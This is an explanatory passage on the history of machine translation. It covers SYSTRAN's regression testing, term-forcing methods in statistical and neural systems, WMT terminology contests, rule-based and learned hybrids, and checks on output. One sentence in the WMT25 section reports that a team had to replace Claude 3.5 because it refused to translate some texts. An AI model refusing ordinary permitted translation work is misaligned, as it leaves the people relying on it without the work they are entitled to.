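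The reasons for keeping Apertium are mostly practical. Word order is nearly the same in such pairs, so a fairly small set of rules can handle much of the translation. Apertium is free, runs on an ordinary computer and doesn't need millions of translated sentences, which many smaller languages lack. Editors can also add their preferred word forms to its dictionary. When it meets an unknown word, it normally copies the word and marks it with an asterisk. This is milder than METEO's rejection, because the reader still gets the rest of the sentence.

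### What the rules added

The Canadian evidence suggests that most of METEO's accuracy came from its narrow subject. A translation memory with no grammar rules exactly reproduced the published translation of 77% of sentences. AVIATION, which had an extensive grammar, produced text that took a long time to correct.

METEO's rules added a definite boundary between sentences it would translate and sentences it wouldn't. A translation memory can have a boundary too, if it accepts only exact matches, but then it can't translate anything new. A grammar can accept sentences that nobody has written before. Suppose a dictionary lists 50 weather conditions, 20 changes, 30 places and 20 times. The last three parts are optional, so the pattern allows

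50 × 21 × 31 × 21 = 683,550

sentences, although some would make no sense. A linguist can read all 120 entries in an afternoon, and the program will reject anything that doesn't fit the pattern. A neural system has no such list. Its developers can tell it to hold back translations that it rates as improbable, but that rating is another learned estimate, and it can be wrong too.

A sentence inside the boundary can still contain a mistake. If a forecaster typed "HIGHS" instead of "LOWS", METEO would accept the sentence and translate the mistake. A boundary is also less useful when the subject is broad. AVIATION left almost half of its material untranslated, and the rest needed heavy correction.

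Rejecting a sentence safely also depends on having someone to translate it. METEO could reject the Winnipeg warning because a translator was at the terminal. In January 2026 Canada's environment department (ECCC) published *Demonstration of a Generative AI Translation Tool Specialized in Meteorological Jargon*, a request for information about tools that translate "WITHOUT human intervention". Such a tool could still detect an unknown word in a hurricane warning, but it would have no translator to send the sentence to.

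## What happened when people tried to fix an error?

The US Air Force began translating Russian with SYSTRAN in July 1970, and the developers kept repairing the system afterward. In one five-year period they added about 30,000 word stems to its dictionaries. They also doubled the number of routines for homographs, different words with the same spelling, such as the Russian *zhiloy*, which SYSTRAN translated as "by a vein". Readers often said the translations were getting better. But editors noticed that some things had stopped working, and new versions often crashed.

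### Seven better, three worse

*Quality Control Procedures in Modification of the Air Force Russian-English MT System* (Bostad, 1982) describes how the Air Force measured how often changes to SYSTRAN made its translations worse. From 1978 it had a program that compared the output of two versions of SYSTRAN and printed every sentence whose English had changed. People then judged whether each change was an improvement. Over several months, they consistently found about seven improvements for every three sentences that got worse.

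At that rate, if the developers' fixes changed 1,000 sentences, 700 would get better and 300 would get worse, a net gain of 400.

A separate evaluation in 1979–80 gave a similar figure, with Bostad reporting that about 30% of the changed sentences had got worse. Wilks (1992) explains the method in *SYSTRAN*. Wilks also checked whether changes made for scientific texts helped with social and political ones, and found a net improvement of 20%. If both figures refer to the same sentences, about half of the changed sentences got better, three in ten got worse, and the rest stayed the same in quality.

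Wilks (2004), in *Interlingual Machine Translation Systems*, a message to a mailing list, recalled that SYSTRAN was then translating 70–80% of Russian sentences acceptably. That makes the damage less surprising, because if three-quarters of the sentences are already acceptable, a change that disturbs sentences at random can spoil three times as many as it can repair.

### The ripple effect

Bostad found the "ripple effect" strongest in the programs that analyzed whole sentences. Several programmers had written them, the code was "extremely complex and interwoven", and later decisions depended on earlier ones. If a developer makes SYSTRAN prefer the adjective "residential" for *zhiloy*, this corrects the sentence about airports, but in a text about mining SYSTRAN may then write "residential" where the word means a vein of ore. Any later program that needs a noun there will then make an error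 too.

The Air Force and its developers responded by slowing down. They worked on no more than five to seven general grammar problems in each three-month cycle, and they shelved a problem if they couldn't find enough sentences to illustrate it.

The developers also began keeping their test sentences. Before, they had often changed a homograph routine because of one badly translated sentence and kept only the new code. Now each routine they revised got a permanent collection of 15 to 125 sentences, including some in which the routine should do nothing. They had to rerun the whole collection whenever they changed the routine again, and they allowed no deterioration.

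Bostad worried least about dictionary changes. Three or four people reviewed each change, and whoever proposed it had to supply evidence, such as the phrase in context. The most important entries were locked, and changing one required a password and a joint decision by senior people from the Air Force and the developer.

Pigott (1993) gives an example of an error that a dictionary can fix. In 1976 SYSTRAN translated "on the other hand" into French as *sur l'autre main*, which refers to an actual hand. A dictionary entry that translates the whole phrase as *d'autre part* fixes the error. The entry would fail on "On the other hand she wore two rings", but few texts contain such sentences.

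Before accepting a new version, the Air Force ran it and the old one on about 30,000 random sentences. Bostad called this the crucial test, because a repair can work on the sentences people collected for it and still make other translations worse. A new version typically changed the translations of 1–3% of sentences, so someone had to read 300 to 900 pairs of translations. At the old rate, 90 to 270 of those would have been worse than before, and the Air Force would presumably have sent the version back. Bostad considered the results "quite satisfactory" but gave no new ratio, so it isn't clear how close the Air Force came to its goal of zero worse translations.

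By 2007 SYSTRAN itself had a less ambitious rule. It required eight improvements for each deterioration, as Dugast and colleagues explained. (A combination of SYSTRAN with a statistical component failed this test.)

| For 1,000 sentences that got better or worse | Better | Worse | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force comparisons, about 1978 (7:3) | 700 | 300 | 400 |
| SYSTRAN's rule, 2007 (8:1) | 889 | 111 | 778 |

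After almost 40 years' experience with its own rules, SYSTRAN still planned for about one deterioration in every nine changes. The table doesn't show how much SYSTRAN improved, because the first row describes what happened and the second sets a minimum.

### Changing the numbers in a statistical system

An engineer could repair a phrase-based system by editing an entry in the phrase table, changing the weights or adding training texts. In the earlier example with invented figures, the program chose "the strike" over "painting" because its language model gave "the strike" a higher probability. If an engineer raised the phrase probability of "painting" from 0.4 to 0.6, its score would rise from −3.92 to −3.52, above the −3.71 of "the strike".

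This edit can affect only sentences that contain the same German phrase, but it won't work in all of them. If the language model assigns "the strike" more than about seven times the probability of "painting" in some other sentence, the system will still output "the strike". An engineer who wanted certainty could delete the entry for "the strike", or use a feature of the free program Moses that lets users specify the translation of a marked phrase.

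Lowering the language model's weight from 0.5 to 0.2 also produces "painting". But the program uses that weight for every choice in every sentence. *Das Gericht schmeckt gut* means "The dish tastes good", but *Gericht* can also mean "court". With the invented figures below, the same change of weight makes the program mistranslate this sentence.

| | "court" | "dish" |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase probability | 0.6 | 0.3 |
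| Language model probability | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| Score with a language model weight of 0.5 | −3.96 | **−3.62** |
| Score with a language model weight of 0.2 | **−1.89** | −2.17 |

The phrase table gives "court" a higher probability than "dish" because that meaning is more common in the training texts. At the old weight, the language model's higher score for "dish" outweighs this difference. At the new weight it no longer does, and the translation becomes "the court tastes good".

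Adding texts changes the counts. In the earlier example, 60 of the 100 cases of "there is" were paired with *es gibt*. If the engineer adds software manuals that contribute 50 more cases, all with other translations, the probability of that pairing falls from 0.6 to 0.4, even in texts unrelated to software. Engineers would normally rerun the tuning program afterwards, because the old weights had been tuned for the old probabilities. After that, even a sentence that contains none of the new words can be translated differently.

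### Forcing a word on a neural network

A neural network has no entry for *Streichen* that anyone could edit. Developers have therefore looked for other ways to make it use a specified word, mainly for customers with a glossary of technical terms. *Evaluating Terminology Translation Methods* (Salmenkivi-Friberg, Hauhio and Nieminen, 2026) explains several of these methods and compares their results.

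Constrained decoding changes how the program searches for a translation, but not the network. In ordinary beam search, the program keeps a handful of the most probable partial translations, extends each by a word, keeps the best of the results and repeats. Suppose the English must contain "painting". The program then keeps two groups of partial translations, those with the word and those without it. At every step it also tries adding "painting" to each translation that lacks it, and puts the results in the group with the word. It can finish a sentence only from that group. The network's own probabilities determine where the word goes.

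The word is certain to appear, but the sentence may not make sense. "Why did Mr Muschler stop the strike with painting?" would meet the requirement. Keeping the extra groups also takes more computing. A simpler version doesn't let the program stop until the word has appeared. If the network gives the word a low probability, the program may go on writing other words forever.

Placeholders keep the term out of the network's input. The program replaces *Streichen* with a neutral symbol such as TERM1, the network copies the symbol into its translation, and the program then replaces the symbol with "painting". If the network drops the symbol, the program has nothing to replace. The network must also translate the surrounding words without the term. To translate "the TERM1" into German, it must choose *der*, *die* or *das* without the noun that determines the right choice.

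Developers can also train the network to follow a glossary. They take ordinary sentence pairs, pick a word in the source sentence, and insert its translation between special markers, either in place of the word or right after it. After many examples, the network learns to use the marked words in its output. If the developers always insert the dictionary form, the network also learns to add the right endings.

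A network trained this way can still ignore the marked word, especially if the original word is next to it. This is sometimes an advantage, because a glossary entry can be longer than a sentence needs. One of the Finnish glossaries in the comparison has the English entry "presenting official of the Government", where a normal sentence might just have "presenting official". A program that always inserts the full entry will write some repetitive sentences.

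Salmenkivi-Friberg and colleagues had three people judge five systems' Finnish translations of 100 English sentences. Two of the systems used constrained decoding. A network trained with marked terms did better than both on fluency, preserving the meaning and using the terms correctly. So did Gemma 3, a language model that received the terms in its prompt, although it left more terms untranslated than the others. The judges agreed only moderately about which terms were correct. But two of the researchers had worked for the company that owns the main constrained-decoding system and had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

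They also found that term accuracy, the usual automatic measure, correlated only weakly with the judges' opinions of the terms, at 0.195, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Term accuracy is the share of required terms that appear in the output, so constrained decoding scores 100% unless the program fails to finish.

### User dictionaries and retraining

SYSTRAN kept user dictionaries when it switched to neural networks, so customers could still enter their own terms. These entries used to be part of the rules that produced the translation, but a neural engine has no such rules, so they presumably have to work through a method like those above.

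Retraining on a customer's texts is a less direct way to teach terms. In *Findings of the WMT25 Terminology Translation Task*, Semenov, Huang and colleagues (2025) report that one team in the WMT conference's terminology contest retrained a SYSTRAN model on texts about the right subject, and it used 44.1% of the required terms. The figure was the same whether the organisers supplied the right glossary or a list of random words, so the model apparently didn't use the glossary. The team also tried to train another neural model to follow the glossary. That model used 17.5% of the terms, compared with 48.8% for a version trained without the glossary.

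Retraining a network to fix one error can easily cause new mistakes, because each training step adjusts numbers that the network uses for all sentences. Even if developers train on the same texts and change only the random starting point, the new network can have the same average score but make different mistakes.

*The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu* (2026) describes a translation system for an Indigenous language of the Amazon. Longer training raised the system's overall score but reduced the number of terms it got right. Adding glossary hints worked better. The researchers checked all 34 terms that changed between right and wrong because of the hints, and found 26 gains and only one real regression. That easily passes SYSTRAN's 8:1 test, but the check covered only the terms, not the rest of each sentence.

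Retraining can also help in unexpected places. In *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task*, Liao and Melero (2026) trained a model to follow glossaries using examples from medical texts. When they used only examples that an earlier model had got wrong, the new model used 89.9% of the required terms in software texts, compared with 78.7% when they used only examples the earlier model had translated correctly. The gain was largest for translation into Russian, from 70.5% to 86.2%, although none of the glossary examples were in Russian. The researchers could discover this ripple effect only by testing.

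Developers can limit unwanted changes by mixing old training examples with the new ones, penalising the network for moving its numbers far from their old values, or training the new version partly on the old version's translations. These methods tend to preserve old mistakes along with the good translations, and none guarantees that a particular sentence stays right. They may also preserve the wrong abilities. The title of a paper by Scholz, Thulke and colleagues, listed in Machine Translate's conference programme *WMT26*, states that general methods against forgetting don't preserve language models' ability to follow translation instructions when developers train the models further for translation.

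### A line in the prompt

A user can tell a large language model in the prompt that *Streichen* means "painting" here. The WMT25 terminology contest tested how well this kind of fix works. Most of the 20 systems in its main track used a language model in some way.

In that track, the systems translated sentences from the software company SAP's help pages into German, Russian and Spanish. Each sentence had a glossary of one or two terms. The organisers tested each system with the right glossary, with random words from the human translation, and with no glossary. One of the two joint winners apparently used OpenAI's o3. It produced 49.2% of the required terms when given random words and 99.1% when given the right glossary.

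The rest of the translation didn't seem to get worse. The system scored 63.6 without a glossary and 71.0 with the right one on chrF++, which counts short runs of letters and words shared with a human translation. But much of that gain came from giving the system part of the answer, since random words from the human translation also raised the score, to 68.1.

A second track used reports from Hong Kong's monetary authority, with texts of up to 2,000 words and glossaries of up to 1,000 entries. The four competing systems used only 73–84% of the glossary terms overall. One system used 96.6% when translating from English into Chinese but 62.4% in the other direction. Another team had to replace its language model, Claude 3.5, because it refused to translate some of the texts.

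In 2026 WMT dropped the single sentences, on which systems were nearly perfect, and used only documents. In the glossary track, systems translated English into Polish and Spanish into Basque, and each glossary covered the whole collection of texts. Liao and Melero give the official results for the eight of 22 entries that used the most required terms. These entries scored between 93.4% and 95.7%, compared with 96.4% for the human translation.

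These scores are a limited measure of quality. In Polish, one system used 97.2% of the prescribed terms, while the human translation used 93.6%. The system may have repeated a term where the translator had a good reason to use another.

Liao and Melero saw this happen with "both the boot lid and the trunk lid". The glossary gave the same Polish term for both, so a translation that followed it would mean "both the boot lid and the boot lid". When their model edited its own draft, it replaced the second term with a different word. This broke the glossary but raised an automatic quality score. They accepted an edit only if it raised the quality score and did not reduce the number of required terms in the translation. The Air Force had also checked what an improvement had spoiled before accepting it.

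The organisers subtitled their 2026 findings "The Hard Part is Finding the Terms, Not Using Them". Liao and Melero's system, for example, searched the source text for glossary terms and passed only the entries it found to the language model. If the search failed to recognise an inflected form, the model didn't receive the entry and couldn't use it. A developer can trace this error in the same way as a failed lookup in an older dictionary-based system.

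### Which repairs were cheap, certain and safe?

The table compares the main kinds of repair. The costs are rough judgements.

| Repair | Cost | Does it work? | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, dictionary entry | Low, plus review | Nearly always, if the entry matches | Mostly sentences with the same word |
| Rule-based, grammar | High, needs a specialist | Usually, after debugging | Hard to foresee |
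| Phrase-based, one entry | Low | Depends on the language model | Sentences with the same phrase |
| Phrase-based, new texts or weights | Moderate | Uncertain | Possible in any sentence |
| Neural, constrained decoding | Low, but slower translation | The word always appears | Clumsy or wrong wording around it |
| Neural, marked terms | Special training, then low | Usually | Mostly the same sentence |
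| Neural, further training | Moderate to high | Uncertain | Possible in any sentence, good or bad |
| LLM, glossary in the prompt | Very low | 93–99% of terms in the best WMT entries | Possible anywhere in that text |

Narrow repairs were the safest in every kind of system. A SYSTRAN dictionary entry was more reliable than a line in a prompt, but adding the line doesn't require a password, a specialist or a three-month cycle. A bad line also does no lasting damage, because it disappears with the prompt.

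A glossary can fix only words, though. It can change Mr Muschler's "strike" to "painting", but it can't make a system translate *Ich hätte nicht lesen gedurft* as "I would not have been allowed to read". A linguist working on a rule-based system had a specific place to write that fix. Someone using a language model can add an instruction or a few examples to the prompt, but has to test the change to see how often it works.

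The linguist also had to test the change. Developers could read the rules to find where to make a change, but they discovered its side effects by comparing old and new translations. That method works equally well on a system nobody can read, if the user still has the old version. The Air Force kept a copy of each version it accepted and decided when to move to the next. When people use a language model through a company's website, the company usually decides when they get the new version.

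## What happened when rules and learned components were combined in translation?

Hybrid translation systems combined hand-written rules with components learned from data, which makes them the closest thing in translation's history to neurosymbolic AI. Most translated better than the rules alone. But the learned component usually ran last and could rewrite anything the rules had produced, so a developer could no longer fully explain the final text by reading the rules.

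### Which part has the last word?

*Comparing different architectures of hybrid Machine Translation systems* (Thurmair, 2009) sorts hybrids by how closely they join their parts. Some run complete systems one after another or side by side, some add pieces of one method to the other, and a few build a new system from components of both. For someone who wants to check the output, which part determines the final text matters more than how closely the parts are joined.

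| Combination | Part with the last word |
|---|---|
| A learned editor rewrites the output of a rule-based system | The learned editor |
| Rules or dictionaries supply material to a learned system | The learned system |
| A program learns dictionary entries and adds them to a rule-based system | The rules |
| Several engines translate and a selector picks from their output | The selector, usually learned |
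| Rules protect or check certain parts of learned output | The rules, for those parts only |

Eisele, Federmann and colleagues (2008) tried two hybrid designs in *Hybrid Machine Translation Architectures within and beyond the EuroMatrix project*. In one, several engines translated the same text, and a statistical program selected and combined the best expressions from their translations. In the other, they added learned dictionary entries to a rule-based system.

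Thurmair noticed that adding a rule-based system's phrases to a phrase table could produce output less grammatical than the rule-based system's own, because the statistical program "runs last" and may put good phrases together badly. Published experiments with selectors reported gains of 2 to 3 BLEU points (on the usual 100-point scale), but in the 2009 WMT workshop the combinations did no better than the best single system. Thurmair also thought that few users could afford to run more than two engines at once.

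### An editor trained on SYSTRAN's mistakes

The learned editor was the most studied design. Rule-based systems tend to repeat their mistakes, and a program can learn to correct a repeated mistake. Simard, Ueffing and colleagues (2007), in *Rule-based Translation With Statistical Phrase-based Post-editing*, trained such an editor on texts that people had already translated, so nobody had to correct SYSTRAN's output. They ran SYSTRAN on the originals and paired each of its sentences with the human version. Then they trained an ordinary phrase-based system to "translate" SYSTRAN's French into human French, and did the same for English.

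These are the BLEU scores from tests on parliamentary debates, with over 32 million words of training text per language, and on news commentary, with about 1 million.

| System | Debates, into French | Debates, into English | News, into French | News, into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYSTRAN alone | 23.1 | 20.1 | 24.4 | 18.1 |
| Phrase-based alone | 31.0 | 30.9 | 26.0 | 25.2 |
| SYSTRAN, then the editor | 31.1 | 30.6 | 28.8 | 26.8 |

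The combination did clearly better on news, where training text was scarce, but had no real advantage on the debates. In a further experiment, the editor needed only 2,000 to 5,000 sentence pairs to improve on SYSTRAN. A phrase-based system alone caught up with the combination at between 100,000 and 1 million pairs. The rules therefore partly substituted for data, and they became less valuable as the data grew.

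The editor had no access to the original sentence. If it were given Lucy's translation of the question about Mr Muschler, "Why did Mr Muschler stop with the strike?", it could learn to remove "with". But "the strike" could also be a correct translation of the German *Streik*, a workers' strike, and the editor could not determine from the English which German word had been used. Simard and colleagues suggested giving a future editor access to the source. They also noted that they had treated SYSTRAN as a "black box", although its rules were the part that people could read.

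### 145 better, 79 worse

In a companion study, Dugast and colleagues examined how the editor changed SYSTRAN's sentences. For German to English, it raised BLEU by around 10 points. A typical improvement turned "the 12 applicant countries on the way to the entry" into "the 12 candidate countries along the road to accession". Depending on the language pair, the editor changed 95% to 100% of sentences and 23% to 35% of words.

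They then judged the individual changes in 100 sentences translated from English to French. The table groups some of their categories.

| Kind of change | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of term, same meaning | 59 | 7 |
| Fixed expressions | 15 | 1 |
| Articles and other determiners | 20 | 3 |
| Prepositions | 12 | 9 |
| Words replaced by others with a different meaning | 15 | 24 |
| Tense, gender and number | 8 | 20 |
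| Everything else | 16 | 15 |
| **All changes** | **145** | **79** |

Another 43 changes made the text neither better nor worse. The 145 improvements amounted to 1.8 for each deterioration, while SYSTRAN's own rule for accepting a change required eight. Dugast and colleagues acknowledged that the combination did not meet this requirement, though they called the results very good. Net gains were larger in the German and Spanish samples, but different criteria applied there, and the researchers advised against comparing those results with the French figures.

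The worst changes altered the meaning. SYSTRAN had translated "Despite occasional grumbles" correctly as *En dépit des grognements occasionnels*. The editor replaced this with *En dépit des maux économiser*, roughly "Despite the ills to save money".

A developer could still trace *grognements* to an entry in SYSTRAN's dictionary, but the final text no longer contained that word. *Économiser* came from the editor's phrase table and weights, which contain no linguistic reason for it. Changing SYSTRAN's dictionary might not help, because the editor had been trained on the old output and might handle the new wording badly or change it back.

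The rules still explained the structure of the sentence. The editor moved words only short distances, so a developer investigating a misplaced clause could usually look for the cause in SYSTRAN.

The first three rows of the table contain 94 improvements and 11 deteriorations, a ratio of 8.5 to 1. An editor confined to those changes would have passed SYSTRAN's test on this sample, though it is easy to pick the right categories after seeing the results. Dugast and colleagues drew a similar lesson and proposed either adding linguistic constraints to the editor or replacing it with several learned components, each for a narrow task inside SYSTRAN, such as choosing between the senses of a word.

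### Protecting names and numbers

Two years later, in *Statistical Post Editing and Dictionary Extraction*, the same three researchers (Dugast, Senellart and Koehn, 2009) replaced names, dates and numbers with neutral symbols to protect them from the editor, and left their translation to SYSTRAN's rules. They also deleted every entry in the editor's phrase table that lost or added one of these symbols. One such entry would have replaced a date with the word *et* ("and").

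This is close to a proof, because a phrase-based program uses every word of its input exactly once. If no entry in its table can lose or add a date symbol, the final sentence must contain the same date symbols as SYSTRAN's draft, whatever probabilities the editor has learned. Dugast and colleagues didn't present it this way, but an engineer could verify this sort of property for all sentences without understanding the rest of the editor.

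The property is narrow, because the editor could still attach a date to the wrong event, and it got no symbol for a date that SYSTRAN's rules had failed to recognise. The protection also ruled out some good changes. Another deleted entry replaced *décennie* ("decade") with a number followed by *ans* ("years"), which is a reasonable paraphrase.

They also tried a design in which the rule-based system still produced the final translation. A program collected phrase pairs from translated texts, and SYSTRAN's dictionary software turned them into ordinary entries with a part of speech and endings. The program then tested each entry as the Air Force had done earlier, but with BLEU scores in place of a human reader. It translated the relevant training sentences with and without the entry, and kept the entry only if the ratio of improved to worsened sentences was high enough.

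A developer could read all of the new entries, up to 170,000 of them. The entries raised BLEU by 1.7 to 2.8 points on texts like those they came from. But on the news texts used in that year's contest, they added 0.3 points for English to French, while the learned editor, which was harder for a developer to inspect, added 1.4.

### The hybrid at Symantec

The software company Symantec was already using SYSTRAN to draft translations of its manuals when it began a trial of SYSTRAN's learned editor in May 2009. Roturier's *Deploying novel MT technology to raise the bar for quality* describes the trial, in which Symantec measured how close the drafts were to human translations and sorted the editor's changes into improvements and deteriorations.

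| Language | Rise in score | Improvements per deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 12.9 | 1.45 |
| Italian | 9.8 | 3 |
| Simplified Chinese | 5.5 | 2.2 |
| French | 4.8 | 3 |

Japanese had the biggest rise in the automatic score and the worst ratio of improvements to deteriorations. The people who corrected the Japanese text also thought it had got worse. They reported that important words such as "not" had disappeared and that words with no basis in the source had been added, though 203 of the 480 segments needed no correction. The Chinese team estimated that its experience had improved by 8%, and the French and Italian teams worked slightly faster.

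Symantec also had an older kind of editor, a set of search-and-replace patterns that its staff had written by hand. One pattern moved file names in German text, changing *Die Local.cfg Datei* to *Die Datei Local.cfg*. The patterns made about 50 improvements for each deterioration, but raised the automatic score by only about one point. Each pattern did so little that a person could predict its effect.

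The learned editor also made translation about five times slower. Symantec had to send its texts to SYSTRAN for training, and meanwhile its staff kept updating their own dictionaries, so the rules gradually became different from the version the editor had been trained to correct. Roturier wrote that the statistical layer had reduced the confidence people could place in the rules. One suggestion was to use the rules alone for certain types of sentence, but the system would have needed a way to identify those sentences.

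*An Evaluation of Statistical Post-editing Systems Applied to RBMT and SMT Systems* (Béchara, Rubino and colleagues, 2012) later tested the design on Symantec texts translated from French to English. Judges found that the statistical post-editor improved 99 of 200 sentences but made 40 worse. They also slightly preferred the combination to a purely statistical system, choosing it for 40 sentences and the statistical system for 28, with 132 ties. Sentence-level BLEU favored the purely statistical system, scoring it higher on 125 sentences and the combination higher on 50. So the judges saw some value in the rules that BLEU did not capture.

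### Hybrids after the neural change

Neural networks soon replaced phrase-based systems as the strongest learned translators, but they had trouble with rare words and were hard to correct. Researchers tried to combine them with phrase tables. A phrase table is also learned, but people can read and edit it, so these combinations also raise the question of which component decides the final translation.

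*Pre-Translation for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) describes a neural network that rewrote the output of a phrase-based system. Given only this draft, the network did no better than one translating directly from the source. Adding the original sentence to its input, as Simard and colleagues had suggested for their editor, improved the score by up to 1.8 BLEU points. The network could then use the draft for rare words and still draw on the source.

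*Neural Machine Translation Leveraging Phrase-based Models in a Hybrid Search* (2017) describes a program that could extend a translation with either a neural network's next word or a whole phrase from a phrase table. This raised BLEU scores by up to 2.3 points. The paper notes that developers of phrase-based systems can easily add an "override", a fixed translation for a troublesome phrase. But in the hybrid, the network scored every phrase, so it could presumably reject one that a developer had wanted.

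Statistical translation still helped for a while. *The University of Cambridge's Machine Translation Systems for WMT18* (2018) reported better results from adding it to a group of strong neural networks. A year later, the survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) warned that some combinations may hold back a neural system that is much stronger than its partner. These hybrids lost their purpose as the networks improved, just as SYSTRAN's rules became less useful to the learned editor once there was enough data.

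Hybrids have lasted longer where neural networks lack data. The *Survey of Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2021) explains that networks may hallucinate when they were trained on little text in a language, while a rule-based system can rely on its dictionary. Developers also commonly used rules for small, regular items. *Contribution au Niveau de l'Approche Indirecte à Base de Transfert* (2019) describes how statistical systems often used special rules to translate numbers and dates, then put the results back into the sentence. The placeholders that developers use for glossary terms in neural systems work in much the same way.

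### Rules as teachers

In 2024 WMT held a contest for translation from Spanish into three small languages of Spain, with the rule-based system Apertium as the baseline. *Findings of the WMT 2024 Shared Task Translation into Low-Resource Languages* (Sánchez-Martínez, Pérez-Ortiz et al., 2024) reports these BLEU scores.

| Language | Speakers (approx.) | Apertium | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aragonese | 25,000 | 61.1 | 63.2 |
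| Aranese | 4,500 | 28.8 | 30.4 |
| Asturian | 250,000 | 17.0 | 23.2 |

The test may have favored Apertium in the first two languages, because experts had produced the reference translations by correcting its drafts. Still, most of the best entries depended on it. Their developers ran Apertium on large amounts of Spanish text, a million sentences in one case, and trained neural networks on the results. Two teams also used Apertium to clean their data. They discarded a Spanish sentence and its supposed translation if the translation differed too much from Apertium's.

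This lets a network learn from rules in a language with few translated texts, but the network then translates without Apertium. The network may have learned Apertium's mistakes, and correcting the faulty rule won't correct the network. The developer would have to produce new training text and retrain the network, which can have side effects.

In *Hybrid Distillation from RBMT and NMT*, De Gibert, Aulamo and colleagues (2024) translated each training sentence with both Apertium, a rule-based system, and a neural system. They kept whichever version was closer to the human translation and trained smaller networks on the selection, aiming to save computing without losing much quality. In Aragonese, their entries scored between 49.1 and 52.7, well below Apertium itself, but in Asturian they did slightly better than Apertium.

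One team in the contest did use rules to override a network's output. Its program compared the length of each Aragonese or Aranese translation with that of the Spanish sentence. If the translation was far too long or too short, the program replaced it with Apertium's. The check is easy to understand and should catch some of the worst hallucinations, but it can't catch a missing "not", which hardly changes the length.

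The same team won the Asturian contest with a commercial language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 20 sample translations chosen for each sentence. It kept the length check but dropped Apertium. When a translation failed the check, the program had the model generate another.

### A dictionary for a language model

Language models can also use rule-based tools directly. *Do Rule-Based Tools Help LLMs Translate Endangered Uralic Languages in the Prompt* (Chelombitko and Hämäläinen, 2026) tested this on Komi-Zyrian, Moksha, Erzya and Udmurt, which have good dictionaries and grammatical analysers but few texts for a model to learn from. Qwen3.8-27B translated 68 sentences from each language into English, and a linguist checked the translations.

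| Help for the model | Accepted translations, of 272 |
|---|---|
| None | 13 |
| Dictionary entries and grammatical analyses in the prompt | 43 |
| Access to the dictionary and analyser as tools | 55 |

The gain from the prompt came from the dictionaries. For Udmurt, whose dictionary had no English side, the grammatical analyses alone brought no improvement. The tools were also hard to use. Fourteen of the 31 models in the wider study never called them, and about half of all calls named a language the software didn't support. These results concern one literary text, and only one linguist judged the translations.

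The model still wrote the final sentence and could misuse correct information. Without help, it translated a Moksha sentence meaning "His chin trembled" as "The sun is setting." With the analyses in its prompt, it wrote "She is trembling," which is much closer, but an English reader has no more reason to suspect it than the first translation. Across the three languages with English dictionaries, the analyses greatly reduced the number of translations largely unrelated to the source. More of the remaining errors involved a single wrong word or the wrong person.

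### Hybrids built for checking

The developers of these systems mostly wanted better translations at a lower cost. Thurmair's advice on choosing a design covered its intended use, its translation quality and the data available, but not whether anyone could verify the output. *Latest trends in hybrid machine translation and its applications* (Fonollosa and Costa-jussà, 2015) gives the goal as combining the best properties of each method. The record therefore shows that a hybrid easily loses the traceability of its rules when nobody prioritizes keeping it, but not that this loss is inevitable.

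*LLM-Assisted Rule Based Machine Translation for Low/No-Resource Languages* (Coleman, Krishnamachari and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that translates English into Owens Valley Paiute, a critically endangered Indigenous American language with almost no published text. Rules determine the final wording in Paiute. Coleman and colleagues mainly wanted to help learners and to avoid needing translated texts, but their design also lets a user check the result.

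A language model first breaks the English into simple statements, each with a subject, a verb and perhaps an object. A program then builds the Paiute sentences from a short word list and grammar rules that prevent invalid combinations. The language model never writes Paiute. Finally, the program describes each Paiute sentence in English labels, and the model turns the labels into an ordinary English sentence for the user to read.

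For example, "Birds will migrate and return" came back as "That bird will migrate. That bird will return." The user can see that the plural "birds" became singular. The Paiute version also contained "[migrate]" and "[return]" in English, because neither verb was in the word list. In a separate test of translation back into English, the model translated 98 of 100 random Paiute sentences correctly.

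However, the system can express very little. It discards adjectives, adverbs and most other detail, and its entire vocabulary fits on one page. The check also can't catch wrong meanings in the word list, because the program uses the same list in both directions. If the list gave the wrong meaning for a Paiute word, the English that came back would still look right.

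## How are translations checked when the system cannot be read?

Nobody can read a large language model the way a developer can read the Owens Valley Paiute system's word list, so people check its translations instead. They compare each translation with any requirements they can specify in advance, run tests, have another program score it, or read it themselves.

### Why nobody has written the full specification

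A list has one correct sorted order, but a sentence usually has many correct translations. "Why did Mr Muschler stop painting?" and "What made Mr Muschler give up painting?" are both good. A full specification would have to accept every good wording and reject every bad one.

It would also need facts that aren't in the sentence. *Streichen* means painting only if Mr Muschler was using a brush. To translate "you" into German, a translator has to know whether the speakers would use the familiar *du* or the polite *Sie*. The customer's taste matters too, since one publisher may want "Herr Muschler" in an English text and another "Mr Muschler".

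Asking people to judge each translation doesn't settle the matter, because they disagree. For *Hy-MT3*, Tencent's Hunyuan team had ten professional annotators score 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100. The ten scores for one translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points. Translation experts then revised the scores and averaged them into a standard. Given two translations of the same text, the average annotator agreed with this standard about which was better only 54.7% of the time, although the standard came from the annotators' own scores. (Ties may explain part of this.)

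### What a program can check exactly

Some requirements are simple enough for a program to check without understanding either language.

| Requirement | Check | Example of an error that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | The same numbers appear in both texts | "a 45-year-old coach as a passenger", for a coach with 45 elderly passengers |
| Glossary terms | Each required term appears | "Why did Mr Muschler stop the strike with painting?" |
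| Format | Both texts have the same number of paragraphs, links and so on | The right links around the wrong words |
| Language | A language identification program recognises the right language | Any mistranslation into that language |

These checks can also reject good translations. The German *halb drei* (literally "half three") means half past two, so a number check might reject "2:30". Names are harder, because a program needs a list to match *München* to Munich.

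Format checks are the most exact. Some texts in the WMT26 contest contained HTML, the code behind web pages, and the organisers' checking program required the translation to keep the same number of elements. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) applied this requirement to machine translations of about 1,200 structured documents, and 37% failed. A single broken tag can stop a translated video game from working.

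A program can run these checks on every translation and withhold any that fail. This guarantees that every translation a user receives has passed the checks, even if nobody understands the system that wrote it. Ranta's certificates offer a similar guarantee about meaning, but only for sentences that a grammar covers.

### Test suites and related sentences

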